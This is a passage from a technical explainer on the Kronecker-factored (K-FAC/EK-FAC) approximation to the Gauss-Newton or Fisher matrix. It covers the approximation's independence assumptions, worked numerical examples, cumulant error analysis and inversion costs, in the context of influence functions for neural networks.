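This is still exactly the same matrix as before, written in terms of a and g. Estimating it from a finite number of sampled labels adds noise. Dangel and colleagues describe a version that avoids this noise by backpropagating one fixed vector for each network output instead of a gradient from a sampled label. This takes ten backward passes for a classifier with ten classes, but it would be far too slow for a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens.

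The exact formula doesn't make the block easier to invert. The block is an average of many different Kronecker products, which is generally not a Kronecker product itself. The individual terms can't be inverted either, because each is the outer product of a vector with itself, which has no inverse unless the layer has only one weight. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 pre-activations, the block has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

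### The approximating step

K-FAC replaces the average of the Kronecker products with the Kronecker product of the averages:

**E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S.**

For a single pair of weights, the Kronecker approximation replaces E[aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ] with E[aⱼaₗ] E[gᵢgₖ], which is exact if products of activations are uncorrelated with products of gradients. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic set of assumptions would make it exact, although they found it fairly accurate in practice. For a million-weight layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two factors have two million entries in total, compared with a trillion in the exact block.

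A is the M × M second-moment matrix of the input activations. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the activations, and its off-diagonal entries are large when two inputs tend to be active together. Because the means aren't subtracted, an activation that is always 5 has a diagonal entry of 25. When a includes a final 1 for the bias, the last column of A contains the mean activations. A doesn't depend on the labels, so forward passes are enough to estimate it.

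S is the P × P second-moment matrix of the backpropagated pseudo-gradients. A diagonal entry is large when the model's predictions are sensitive to the corresponding pre-activation. An off-diagonal entry is large and positive when raising either of two pre-activations tends to change the predictions in the same way, and large and negative when the changes are opposite. Estimating S takes a backward pass with a sampled label. For every input, the pseudo-gradients average to zero over the sampled labels, so S is also their covariance matrix. The matrix A usually isn't a covariance matrix, because activations such as ReLU outputs are never negative and have positive means.

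A change V to the weight matrix gives another view of the two factors. For an input with activations a, it changes the pre-activations by Va. The curvature along V is then

- E[(Va)ᵀ ggᵀ (Va)] under the exact block
- E[(Va)ᵀ S (Va)] under A ⊗ S.

Both expressions measure how much V would change the model's predictions. The exact block weights each input's change by the sensitivity of the predictions for that input, while K-FAC weights every input's change by the average sensitivity. Martens and Grosse credit this interpretation to Heskes's *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons* (2000).

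Dangel and colleagues motivate the step similarly. Suppose one matrix B has to replace every example's ggᵀ. The B with the smallest total squared error is the average of the ggᵀ matrices, which is S. This doesn't make A ⊗ S the Kronecker product closest to the exact block, because the criterion weights every example equally, while in the block each example's error in ggᵀ is multiplied by its aaᵀ.

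Scaling is another place where code goes wrong. With sums over N examples instead of averages, the approximation is

Σ aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ ≈ (Σ aaᵀ) ⊗ (Σ ggᵀ)/N,

with one division by N. Dangel and colleagues give this form correctly, but their version with averages contains a stray factor of N. In an influence calculation, a curvature matrix that is N times too large has the same effect on the relative scores as damping that is N times too weak.

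### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two pre-activations, and two equally likely training inputs:

- a = (2, 0), with g = (1, 0) or (−1, 0)
- a = (0, 1), with g = (0, 2) or (0, −2).

The two signs of g are equally likely in each case. They come from the sampled labels and disappear in ggᵀ.

A small ReLU network behaves this way. Let W have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let the output be ReLU(s₁) + 2 ReLU(s₂), trained with squared error. The input (2, 0) gives pre-activations (2, −2), so only the unit at s₁ is on. The input (0, 1) gives (−1, 1), so only the unit at s₂ is on. A unit that is off passes back no gradient, which explains the zeros in g. (The pseudo-gradient at the output is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and random values of +1 and −1 have the same second moment.)

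For the input (2, 0), aaᵀ is diag(4, 0) and ggᵀ is diag(1, 0), so their Kronecker product is diag(4, 0, 0, 0). For the input (0, 1), aaᵀ is diag(0, 1) and ggᵀ is diag(0, 4), which gives diag(0, 0, 0, 4). The exact block is the average:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] = diag(2, 0, 0, 2).

K-FAC averages the factors first:

A = ½ diag(4, 0) + ½ diag(0, 1) = diag(2, 0.5)

S = ½ diag(1, 0) + ½ diag(0, 4) = diag(0.5, 2)

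A ⊗ S = diag(2 × 0.5, 2 × 2, 0.5 × 0.5, 0.5 × 2) = diag(1, 4, 0.25, 1).

The two results differ in every entry, most of all for W₂₁, the weight from a₁ to s₂. The unit at s₂ is off whenever a₁ is active, so a small change in W₂₁ affects no prediction on the training data, and its exact curvature is 0. K-FAC gives W₂₁ the largest curvature of the four weights because it multiplies the average square of a₁ by the average squared gradient at s₂. Both averages are large, even though a₁ and the gradient at s₂ are never nonzero on the same input.

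Swapping the gradients between the two inputs shows this loss of information. If (2, 0) came with ±(0, 2) and (0, 1) came with ±(1, 0), the exact block would be completely different, but A and S would stay the same.

| Weight | Connects | Exact, actual pairing | Exact, swapped pairing | A ⊗ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | a₁ to s₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| W₂₁ | a₁ to s₂ | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| W₁₂ | a₂ to s₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
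| W₂₂ | a₂ to s₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The K-FAC column is the average of the two exact columns. More generally, with N examples, A ⊗ S is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ over all N² pairings of one example's activations with the gradients of the same or another example. Only N of those pairings occur in the data.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, measures the size of the error. The exact block has norm 2.83 and K-FAC's error has norm 4.25, so a matrix of zeros would be a closer approximation. The identity matrix, which is also a Kronecker product, has an error of only 2. But this example is extreme, because the activations completely determine which gradients are zero.

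A large error in the matrix also need not produce a large error in the influence scores. In this layer, the gradient of the training example at (2, 0) involves only W₁₁, and that of the example at (0, 1) involves only W₂₂. When the scores are computed from this layer alone, with damping λ = 0.1, the exact block divides by 2.1 for both weights and K-FAC divides by 1.1. K-FAC therefore makes both examples' scores about 1.9 times too large for every query, so their ranking doesn't change. The badly wrong entry for W₂₁ doesn't affect either score because neither gradient involves that weight.

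It does have an effect for a new example with a = (1, 2) and a target of 1. The network's output is 2 and g is (0, 2), so the gradient is 2 for W₂₁ and 4 for W₂₂. Under the exact block, the predicted change in W₂₁ per unit of weight on the example is −2/0.1 = −20, because nothing in the training data constrains W₂₁. Under K-FAC, it is −2/4.1, or about −0.5.

### From faster training to influence functions

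Researchers first applied Kronecker factors to neural networks to speed up training. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix before updating the weights, which is impractical for a large network without an approximation. Heskes proposed a layer-by-layer approximation in 2000 and used it for faster learning and for pruning, which removes unneeded weights. TONGA, a method from 2008, used smaller blocks, one for each unit, so it had to invert one matrix per unit, whereas K-FAC inverts two matrices of roughly the same size per layer.

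Martens and Grosse named the method K-FAC in 2015 and described Heskes's work as the closest to theirs. Heskes computed the gradient factor exactly and fixed the damping by hand, while Martens and Grosse estimated the factor from sampled labels, which works for networks with many outputs, and adjusted the damping during training. On three standard autoencoder problems, in which a network learns to compress and reconstruct images, K-FAC with momentum made orders of magnitude more progress per step than well-tuned stochastic gradient descent. Each step took longer, but training was much faster overall. George and colleagues introduced the corrected form, EK-FAC, in 2018, also for training networks.

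Grosse and colleagues describe their 2023 study as the first to apply EK-FAC to influence functions. They say the largest model in earlier influence-function work was a vision transformer with 300 million parameters. Weights keep changing during training, so Martens and Grosse recomputed the inverse every 20 steps. An influence calculation uses one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't need this repeated recomputation.

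## Which independence assumptions are made, and when do they hold?

K-FAC makes two approximations to the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and each is exact only if certain quantities are uncorrelated. It replaces each layer's block of G with A ⊗ S, which is exact if products of activations are uncorrelated with products of backpropagated gradients. It also sets the blocks between different layers to zero, which is exact if the pseudo-gradients of different layers are uncorrelated. The within-layer condition holds in a few simple cases, but the between-layer condition fails even in some of those.

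### What the within-layer step requires

For any pair of weights, the difference between the exact entry E[aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ] and K-FAC's entry E[aⱼaₗ] E[gᵢgₖ] is a covariance:

**error = Cov(aⱼaₗ, gᵢgₖ).**

A ⊗ S therefore equals the exact block if and only if every product of two activations is uncorrelated with every product of two gradients. Hong and colleagues assume that a and g are independent, which is sufficient but stronger than necessary.

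An error arises here when the typical size of the gradients, or the way they vary together, changes with the activations. Ordinary correlation between an activation aⱼ and a gradient gᵢ can't cause an error, because pseudo-gradients average to zero for every input, which makes aⱼ and gᵢ always uncorrelated.

A unit with one input shows that a² and g² can be uncorrelated even when a and g are dependent. Let the input a be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the weight be 1. The network's output is s when s is positive and 3s when s is negative, and the loss is squared error. The average of g² is then 1 when a = 1 and 9 when a = −1, so g depends on a. But a² is always 1, so its covariance with g² is zero. K-FAC therefore gives the weight's exact curvature, 1 × 5 = 5.

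Now add a bias, currently zero, by appending a 1 to the input. The product of the two inputs is a × 1 = a, and a is correlated with g². The exact block and K-FAC's version are

```
exact = |  5  -4 |        A ⊗ S = | 5  0 |
        | -4   5 |                | 0  5 |
```

The exact eigenvalues are 9 and 1, while both of K-FAC's are 5. The error is in the entry that links the weight and the bias. K-FAC's entry for the bias alone is correct in every network, because the bias's input is always 1.

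Hong and colleagues give two examples of the information K-FAC loses in a larger layer. It can't represent weights that are rarely active and also rarely receive large gradients, or input patterns that produce both large activations and large gradients.

### The error in cumulants

Martens and Grosse write the same error in terms of cumulants, which extend the mean and the covariance to larger groups of variables. The cumulant of one variable, written κ(x), is its mean, and the cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The cumulant of three is the average product of their deviations from their means. For four variables with mean zero, it is

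κ(w, x, y, z) = E[wxyz] − E[wx]E[yz] − E[wy]E[xz] − E[wz]E[xy],

which subtracts everything that the pairwise covariances explain. A cumulant of order k measures interaction that involves all k variables at once and doesn't come from smaller groups.

For any two activations a₁ and a₂ and any two gradients g₁ and g₂, the error is

**κ(a₁, a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₁] κ(a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₂] κ(a₁, g₁, g₂).**

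In the example with a bias, a₁ is the input, a₂ is the constant 1, and g₁ and g₂ are both g. Any cumulant of two or more variables is zero if one of them is constant, so the first two terms are zero. The third term is 1 × (−4) = −4, which is the missing entry.

The proof, in the appendix to Martens and Grosse's paper, starts from the standard identity that the average of a product of four variables is a sum of 15 terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into groups. Each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. Ten of the terms are zero because they contain either the mean of a gradient or the covariance of an activation and a gradient. Two of the remaining five add up to E[a₁a₂] E[g₁g₂], which is K-FAC's entry, and the other three add up to the error.

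The ten terms are zero only because the labels are sampled from the model. A model's probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of that sum is zero. For every input, this makes the average gradient of log p(y) zero when y is drawn from p. The average is still zero after multiplying the gradient by an activation, because the input determines the activation. With training labels, the average may not be zero, and the error formula has extra terms.

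If the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero, so the error is also zero. This is consistent with the fact that uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. The argument fails with training labels because activations and gradients can then be correlated. For example, if a gradient g equaled its activation a, and both were Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, E[a²g²] would be 3 but E[a²] E[g²] would be 1.

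Real activations and gradients aren't Gaussian. ReLU outputs, for example, are never negative and are often exactly zero. Martens and Grosse say they know of no argument that the joint distribution should be close to Gaussian in practice, so the formula is mainly useful for describing the error.

They tested the approximation on a small classifier for MNIST digits shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. The network had four hidden layers of 20 tanh units (tanh is a smooth activation function with values between −1 and 1). They stopped training early, at an error rate of 5%. The approximation error, summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, was 2894.4. The upper bound, which adds the absolute values of the three cumulant terms so that they can't cancel, was 4134.6. The error was 70% of the bound, so the higher-order cumulants predicted its size fairly well. These totals don't show how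 large the error was relative to the Fisher matrix.

### Where the factorisation is exact

Martens and Grosse doubted that realistic assumptions could make the factorisation exact. The cases where it is known to be exact mostly support this view, since those cases involve either trivial data or very simple networks.

All of them follow from one observation. Write E[ggᵀ | x] for the average of ggᵀ over sampled labels when the input is x. Suppose that this matrix is the same matrix C for every x. Averaging first over labels and then over inputs gives

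E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ C] = E[aaᵀ] ⊗ C = A ⊗ S,

because S, the average of a constant matrix, is C. The same argument works if aaᵀ is constant instead. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, prove a version of this condition that also covers layers that use their weights several times.

To check the condition for a given layer, let Jₛ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to that layer's pre-activations. Then

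E[ggᵀ | x] = Jₛᵀ H_out Jₛ,

where H_out is again the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The factorisation is exact if neither Jₛ nor H_out changes from one input to the next.

With only one input, or several copies of it, the factorisation is exact for every layer, activation function and loss. Dangel and colleagues recommend a single-example software test that relies on this. With sampled labels, the equality holds only in the limit of many samples, so they draw 25,000 labels and still allow a relative difference of 5%.

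If no activation function follows the last layer, its pre-activations are the network's outputs, so Jₛ is the identity matrix. For the loss ½‖o − y‖², H_out is also the identity, so the layer's exact block is A ⊗ I, however complicated the earlier layers are. This case occurs in networks that predict continuous quantities, but it covers only the last layer.

**The Kronecker factorization is exact for every layer of a deep linear network under squared error.** A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so its output is W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. For any one layer, let B be the product of all the weight matrices after it. The network's output is Bs, so Jₛ is B for every input, and E[ggᵀ | x] is BᵀB. The layer's exact block is therefore A ⊗ BᵀB. *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks and application to the nonlinear case* (Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin, 2018) proves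 this and shows that the blocks between layers are also exact Kronecker products. The paper notes that such networks have no practical use, since they can only perform linear regression. Theorists study them because training them is still a non-convex problem.

The deep linear case is a good test for software because, unlike the single-input test, it averages over different inputs. Dangel and colleagues recommend it for catching scaling errors. The test works only with the true Fisher matrix. With training labels, the gradient at the output is o − y, which differs between examples even in a linear network. For example, if a network has one weight and two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and errors o − y of 0 and 1, the empirical Fisher is (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/2 = 2, but multiplying the average squared input by the average squared error gives 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. With sampled labels, the average squared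 gradient at the output is 1 for both examples, and both calculations give 2.5.

Activation functions break the condition because Jₛ then includes their slopes, which depend on the input. A ReLU unit that is on for some inputs and off for others is enough to break it, as in the earlier example of a two-input layer.

### Why a softmax output breaks it

In a classifier or language model, the condition fails even at the last layer. If that layer produces the logits, Jₛ is still the identity, but H_out is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which depends on the predicted probabilities and hence on the input. More confident predictions produce smaller pseudo-gradients. With two classes, every entry of H_out has magnitude p₁p₂, which is 0.25 when both classes have probability 0.5 and about 0.01 when one has probability 0.99.

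The logits depend on the last layer's activations, so confidence and activations are related. Suppose a two-class model has one activation a in its last layer and its logits are (a, 0). Two equally common inputs produce a = 1 and a = 5.

| Activation a | a² | p₁p₂ | a² × p₁p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| Average | 13 | 0.102 | 0.181 |

The exact entries have size 0.181, the average of the last column. K-FAC multiplies the averages of the two middle columns and gets 13 × 0.102 = 1.32, about seven times the exact value. The large activation makes the model confident, which makes the gradient small, so large values of a² and g² don't occur together.

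This error should be smaller in transformers that normalise the length of the activations before the last layer, but the dependence remains because the direction of the activations still determines the prediction. The dependence also affects earlier layers, because H_out appears in the formula for E[ggᵀ | x] at every layer. The Kronecker factorisation is therefore not exact for a deep linear network with a softmax output.

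### An error that the diagonal hides

In the earlier two-input example, K-FAC got every diagonal entry wrong. The opposite can happen too: the diagonal can be perfect while K-FAC misses how weights interact. Take a layer with two inputs and two pre-activations, and two equally likely training inputs:

- a = (2, 1), with g = (2, 1) or (−2, −1)
- a = (2, −1), with g = (2, −1) or (−2, 1).

A network with W equal to the identity matrix and output 2s₁ + |s₂| behaves this way under squared error, if random values of +1 and −1 again replace the Gaussian noise at the output. The slope of |s₂| is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second.

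For the first input, aaᵀ and ggᵀ both have rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). For the second, both have rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The off-diagonal entries cancel when averaged, so A and S are both diag(4, 1). In the Kronecker products, however, the two minus signs multiply to a plus, and the corresponding entries don't cancel. With the weights in the order W₁₁, W₂₁, W₁₂, W₂₂, the result is

```
exact = | 16  0  0  4 |      A ⊗ S = | 16  0  0  0 |
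        |  0  4  4  0 |              |  0  4  0  0 |
        |  0  4  4  0 |              |  0  0  4  0 |
        |  4  0  0  1 |              |  0  0  0  1 |
```

Since a₁ is always 2, the only nonzero term in the cumulant formula is E[a₁] κ(a₂, g₁, g₂) = 2 × 2, which is the missing 4.

The exact eigenvalues are 17, 8, 0 and 0, while K-FAC's are 16, 4, 4 and 1. The next table compares the curvature along the exact eigenvectors, scaled to length 1.

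| Direction (W₁₁, W₂₁, W₁₂, W₂₂) | Exact curvature | Curvature under A ⊗ S |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 1) | 17 | 15.1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 1, −1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, −4) | 0 | 1.9 |

Both columns sum to 25 because the two matrices have the same diagonal. K-FAC underestimates the curvature along the two directions that affect the training predictions and overestimates it along the two that don't. For example, raising W₁₁ by a small δ and lowering W₂₂ by 4δ leaves the output unchanged on both inputs. With damping λ = 0.1, the inverse of the exact block multiplies a gradient along (0, 1, −1, 0) by 10, while the inverse of K-FAC's block divides it by 4.1.

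The exact block has only two nonzero eigenvalues because it is an average of two different outer products. A and S have two nonzero eigenvalues each, so A ⊗ S has four. K-FAC also adds nonzero eigenvalues in larger layers when the training set is small relative to the number of weights, so it assigns curvature to directions that the data do not constrain.

K-FAC's success in training networks isn't evidence that such errors are small. Eschenhagen and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why methods of this kind speed up training. The benefit may have little to do with how closely they match the Fisher matrix. For instance, with one common form of damping, K-FAC approximates gradient descent on neuron outputs instead of on weights. Influence functions have no such alternative justification, because their formula uses the inverse of G itself.

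### Gradients in different layers

The full matrix G also has a block for every pair of layers. For layers m and n, it is

G_mn = E[a_m a_nᵀ ⊗ g_m g_nᵀ],

where a_m and g_m are now the activation and gradient vectors of layer m. Hong and colleagues interpret these blocks as measuring how similarly two layers affect the network's outputs. K-FAC, in the form that influence functions use, sets them all to zero. In a network with 50 layers of equal size, this discards 98% of the entries of G.

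The entries in the discarded blocks can be as large as those in the blocks that remain. In the two-weight network from the discussion of the Hessian, each weight is its own layer and every entry of G is 1. Removing the between-layer entries leaves the identity matrix, which changes the eigenvalues from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1.

Similarly, in every plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 1.01 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1.01 leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU preserves positive scaling. The effects of the two changes on the loss must therefore cancel for every input and label. This means that the sum of each parameter times its derivative, taken over the first layer's weights and biases, always equals the same sum over the next layer's weights. Unless these sums are always zero, the gradients of adjacent layers must be correlated.

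### A nearly block-tridiagonal inverse

Natural gradient descent and influence functions use the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Martens and Grosse expect this inverse to be nearly block-tridiagonal, which means that the only large blocks are those within a layer and those between adjacent layers. They don't claim that the Fisher matrix itself is block-diagonal.

The argument treats the Fisher matrix as the covariance matrix of the pseudo-gradients. This is correct when the labels come from the model, because the pseudo-gradients then have mean zero. In the inverse of a covariance matrix, the entry for two variables reflects how much the first variable helps predict the second once all the others are known. The entry is zero if the first variable doesn't help, even if the two are strongly correlated.

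Take three variables in a chain. The first, x₁, has variance 1. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to x₁ gives x₂, and adding more such noise to x₂ gives x₃. Their covariance matrix and its inverse are

```
| 1  1  1 |             |  2  -1   0 |
| 1  2  2 |   inverse:  | -1   2  -1 |
| 1  2  3 |             |  0  -1   1 |
```

All three variables are correlated, so the covariance matrix has no zeros. But given x₂, x₃ provides no further information about x₁, and the entry for x₁ and x₃ in the inverse is zero.

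A network computes its gradients in a similar chain. Each layer receives information from the layer below in the forward pass and from the layer above in the backward pass. Other weights in the same layer should therefore be the most useful for predicting a weight's gradient, followed by weights in the adjacent layers. Martens and Grosse acknowledge that the real process is neither linear nor Gaussian, so this is only a plausible approximation.

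For their small tanh network, they applied the Kronecker factorisation to every block, including those between layers, and then inverted the resulting matrix. As expected, the inverse was close to block-tridiagonal, although the matrix itself was not. They report that the exact Fisher matrix looked similar. They added damping before inverting, which strengthens the diagonal blocks and may account for part of the pattern.

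Keeping only the diagonal blocks gave a poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good approximation of its inverse. A version of K-FAC with a block-tridiagonal inverse was significantly more accurate, even within the diagonal blocks. In the chain example, inverting only the diagonal gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3, while the true diagonal of the inverse is 2, 2 and 1. Ignoring the links between layers makes the diagonal blocks of the inverse too small, because it rules out changes in which one layer compensates for another.

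### When dropping the blocks does no harm

Bernacchia and colleagues found that the block-diagonal version works for a different reason in the deep linear networks they studied. The between-layer blocks of the Fisher matrix aren't zero in these networks, and its inverse isn't block-diagonal either (they use a generalised inverse because the matrix is singular). They show that the off-diagonal blocks contribute as much to the natural gradient as the diagonal ones do, but that dropping them still gives an update in exactly the right direction.

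In the two-weight network without its ReLU, the output is w₂w₁x, with both weights and the input equal to 1. To lower the output by 1, to first order, the natural gradient lowers each weight by 1/2. The block-diagonal version lowers each weight by 1, as if the other were fixed, so the output falls by 2 to first order. With L layers, each layer makes the whole correction, so the update is L times too large.

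For square, invertible weight matrices, the same algebra applies to the gradient of a single training example. Without damping, every influence score would then be L times too large, but the ranking of the examples would stay the same. Bernacchia and colleagues call the agreement fortuitous. Their proof requires linear layers and squared error, and nothing guarantees a constant factor in a network with activation functions.

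### Networks with many output classes

A large number of outputs is another possible justification. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that certain off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian become small relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of classes C grows. The proof covers linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, under both squared error and cross-entropy. The ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√C in the hidden layer and 1/C in the output layer. Ignoring constant factors, the 1/√C scaling gives 0.1 for 100 classes and about 0.003 for a language model with 128,000 possible tokens.

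The hidden-layer rate is easiest to explain under squared error. Each hidden unit has C outgoing weights, one for each class. A unit's curvature with itself is proportional to the sum of the squares of these weights, which grows like C. The curvature between two units is proportional to the sum of the products of their outgoing weights. At random initialisation these products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √C. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, and training can make the outgoing weights of different units similar.

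Collobert's *Large Scale Machine Learning* (2004) instead attributed the near-block-diagonal pattern to cross-entropy, because the off-diagonal blocks contain the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model becomes confident. Dong and colleagues object that, with two classes, the diagonal blocks also contain this factor, so it can't explain why the off-diagonal blocks are smaller.

Hong and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues' many-classes theory as support for block-diagonal curvature in language models. But the blocks in that theorem belong to individual neurons or classes within one layer, whereas each K-FAC block covers a whole layer, so the theorem doesn't show that the blocks between layers are small. It does suggest that S is close to diagonal at initialisation, but K-FAC doesn't need this because it keeps all of S.

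Dong and colleagues offer only observations about the blocks of the Hessian that link different layers. They trained a network with one hidden layer of eight units on synthetic data with 500 classes. Under cross-entropy, the part of the Hessian that links the two layers began with a striped pattern, which faded during training. They conjecture that under squared error, the architecture keeps this part small from the start.

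Treating layers as independent may be less accurate in deeper networks. Hong and colleagues measured the coupling between layers in small tanh networks trained on 8 × 8 images of digits. It fell slightly during training but rose strongly with depth up to eight layers, the most they tested. They didn't test transformers, which are much deeper but also have a different structure.

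## Why is the inverse cheap?

K-FAC's approximations introduce errors, but they produce a matrix that is easy to invert. K-FAC sets the blocks between layers to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. Within a layer, inverting A ⊗ S requires only the inverses of the two small matrices A and S.

### Inverting the factors separately

The mixed-product rule, (K ⊗ L)(X ⊗ Y) = KX ⊗ LY, proves this in one line:

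(A ⊗ S)(A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹) = AA⁻¹ ⊗ SS⁻¹ = I ⊗ I = I.

The Kronecker product of two identity matrices is a larger identity matrix, so

**(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.**

The identity requires both factors to be invertible, as Dangel and colleagues note, and in practice they often aren't. If one input activation is zero on every training example, A has a row of zeros, so it can't be inverted. In a layer that produces the logits of a softmax classifier, S is never invertible, because raising every logit by the same amount changes no prediction and S therefore has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction. Damping removes this obstacle.

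### Keeping the gradient as a matrix

A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹ is as large as A ⊗ S, so writing it out would lose the benefit of keeping the factors separate. To calculate influence, we only need the product of this inverse with a gradient. Let V be the layer's part of that gradient, arranged as a P × M matrix like the weights.

Suppose first that V is a single outer product gaᵀ. Then vec(V) = a ⊗ g, and the mixed-product rule gives

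(A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹)(a ⊗ g) = A⁻¹a ⊗ S⁻¹g = vec(S⁻¹g (A⁻¹a)ᵀ) = vec(S⁻¹ gaᵀ A⁻¹).

The last step uses the symmetry of A. Every matrix is a sum of outer products, and both sides are linear in V, so the same formula holds for any V:

**(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ vec(V) = vec(S⁻¹VA⁻¹).**

No matrix on the right-hand side is larger than V, A or S. Multiplying by S⁻¹ on the left mixes the rows of V, which correspond to pre-activations, and multiplying by A⁻¹ on the right mixes the columns, which correspond to inputs.

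The result, S⁻¹VA⁻¹, also doesn't depend on stacking order. The block is A ⊗ S with stacked columns and S ⊗ A with stacked rows, but both give the same matrix, so code that keeps gradients as matrices doesn't need a stacking convention. Dangel and colleagues give the product rule for both conventions, although they print the dimensions of V swapped in each.

A small case is easy to check by hand. Take

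```
A = | 2  1 |      S = | 3  0 |      V = | 3  0 |
    | 1  2 |          | 0  1 |          | 0  3 |
```

The inverse of A has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), and S⁻¹ is diag(1/3, 1). Then S⁻¹V = diag(1, 3), and

```
S⁻¹VA⁻¹ = | 1  0 |  |  2/3  -1/3 |  =  | 2/3  -1/3 |
          | 0  3 |  | -1/3   2/3 |     |  -1    2  |
```

The large matrix confirms the answer. Stacking the columns of the result gives (2/3, −1, −1/3, 2), and

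```
| 6  0  3  0 |  |  2/3 |     | 3 |
| 0  2  0  1 |  |  -1  |  =  | 0 |
| 3  0  6  0 |  | -1/3 |     | 0 |
| 0  1  0  2 |  |   2  |     | 3 |
```

which is vec(V).

When a layer uses its weights once per example, the formula simplifies further. If the query has activations a_q and gradient g_q, and the training example has a_z and g_z, the layer's contribution to the influence score is, apart from the minus sign,

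(a_qᵀ A⁻¹ a_z)(g_qᵀ S⁻¹ g_z).

The contribution is large only if, after correcting for curvature, the two examples have similar inputs to the layer and similar gradients at its pre-activations. Once A⁻¹a_q and S⁻¹g_q are known, scoring another training example at this layer takes about M + P multiplications instead of MP.

### The saving for one layer

The smallest GPT-2 model has layers with M = 768 inputs and P = 3,072 pre-activations, which gives each of these layers about 2.4 million weights. The table leaves out the bias and constant factors.

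| | Full block | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | (MP)² ≈ 5.6 trillion | M² + P² ≈ 10 million |
| Storage at 4 bytes per entry | 22 terabytes | 40 megabytes |
| Operations to invert | (MP)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | M³ + P³ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations per later product | (MP)² ≈ 5.6 × 10¹² | M²P + MP² ≈ 9 × 10⁹ |

At ten trillion operations per second, inverting the full block would take 15 days and inverting the factors would take three milliseconds. Both inversions would be slower in practice, because inversion is harder to parallelize on a graphics processor than matrix multiplication.

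Inverting the factors instead of the full block saves more computation as layers grow. Doubling both M and P multiplies the number of operations by 64 for the full block and by 8 for the factors. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives the scaling with the number of parameters D for a network whose layers all have the same width. If the number of layers is fixed, decomposing the factors takes on the order of D^1.5 operations, compared with D^3 for the full matrix.

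In this layer, however, the factors A and S together have 4.25 times as many entries as the weight matrix. The ratio is M/P + P/M, which is lowest, at 2, when the layer is square. EK-FAC also stores a measured eigenvalue for every weight, which raises the total to 5.25 times the size of the weight matrix, according to the formula that Grosse and colleagues give.

The larger factor, S, accounts for 94% of the storage here and 98% of the computation for inversion. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) therefore applies the inverse to only one side of the gradient, which in a standard multilayer perceptron means discarding the larger factor. For this layer, that would leave A, which takes only 4.5 × 10⁸ operations to invert. Without S, the method doesn't account for how strongly each pre-activation affects the predictions.

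### One inversion for every query

K-FAC was originally used for training, where the time spent on inversion is a serious problem. Martens and Grosse warn that in a basic implementation, inversion can take longer than the rest of the training step. They considered faster low-rank approximations to the factors, but in some cases these made the updates substantially worse. Inverting once every 20 steps, as they do, still requires 500 inversions per layer over 10,000 steps.

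An influence calculation keeps the weights fixed, so each layer's factors need to be inverted only once for all queries. Grosse and colleagues call the computation this takes "inconsequential". In the GPT-2 layer, the inversion takes about as many operations as three of the later products. With a hundred queries, it accounts for about 3% of the operations needed to invert the factors and compute the products.

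Estimating A and S takes far more work than inverting them. Each input adds an outer product to each factor, which takes about 10 million multiplications in total, so after 3,000 inputs the estimation has already used more computation than the inversion will. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used samples of about five million sentences to fit K-FAC to GPT-2-type models, after compressing the gradients, which makes the factors smaller. Using more data increases the time needed to build A and S but doesn't change their size, so inverting them takes the same amount of work.

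Each query then takes one product per layer. In the GPT-2 layer, this product takes M + P = 3,840 times as many multiplications as passing one input forward through the layer, which is roughly the work of a forward pass on a few long documents. LiSSA instead needs thousands of steps for each query, each taking about as much computation as a gradient.

An accurate inverse is also more worth computing for attribution than for training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that an optimiser can use extra computation either to improve the inverse or to take more steps. More steps are often the better choice because each step uses a noisy gradient, and popular optimisers such as Adam keep only a diagonal matrix. An attribution method has no later steps to correct a poor inverse.

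### Why damping complicates the inverse

The influence formula uses the inverse of G + λI, where λ limits how far the weights move. With K-FAC's block in place of G, the matrix to invert is

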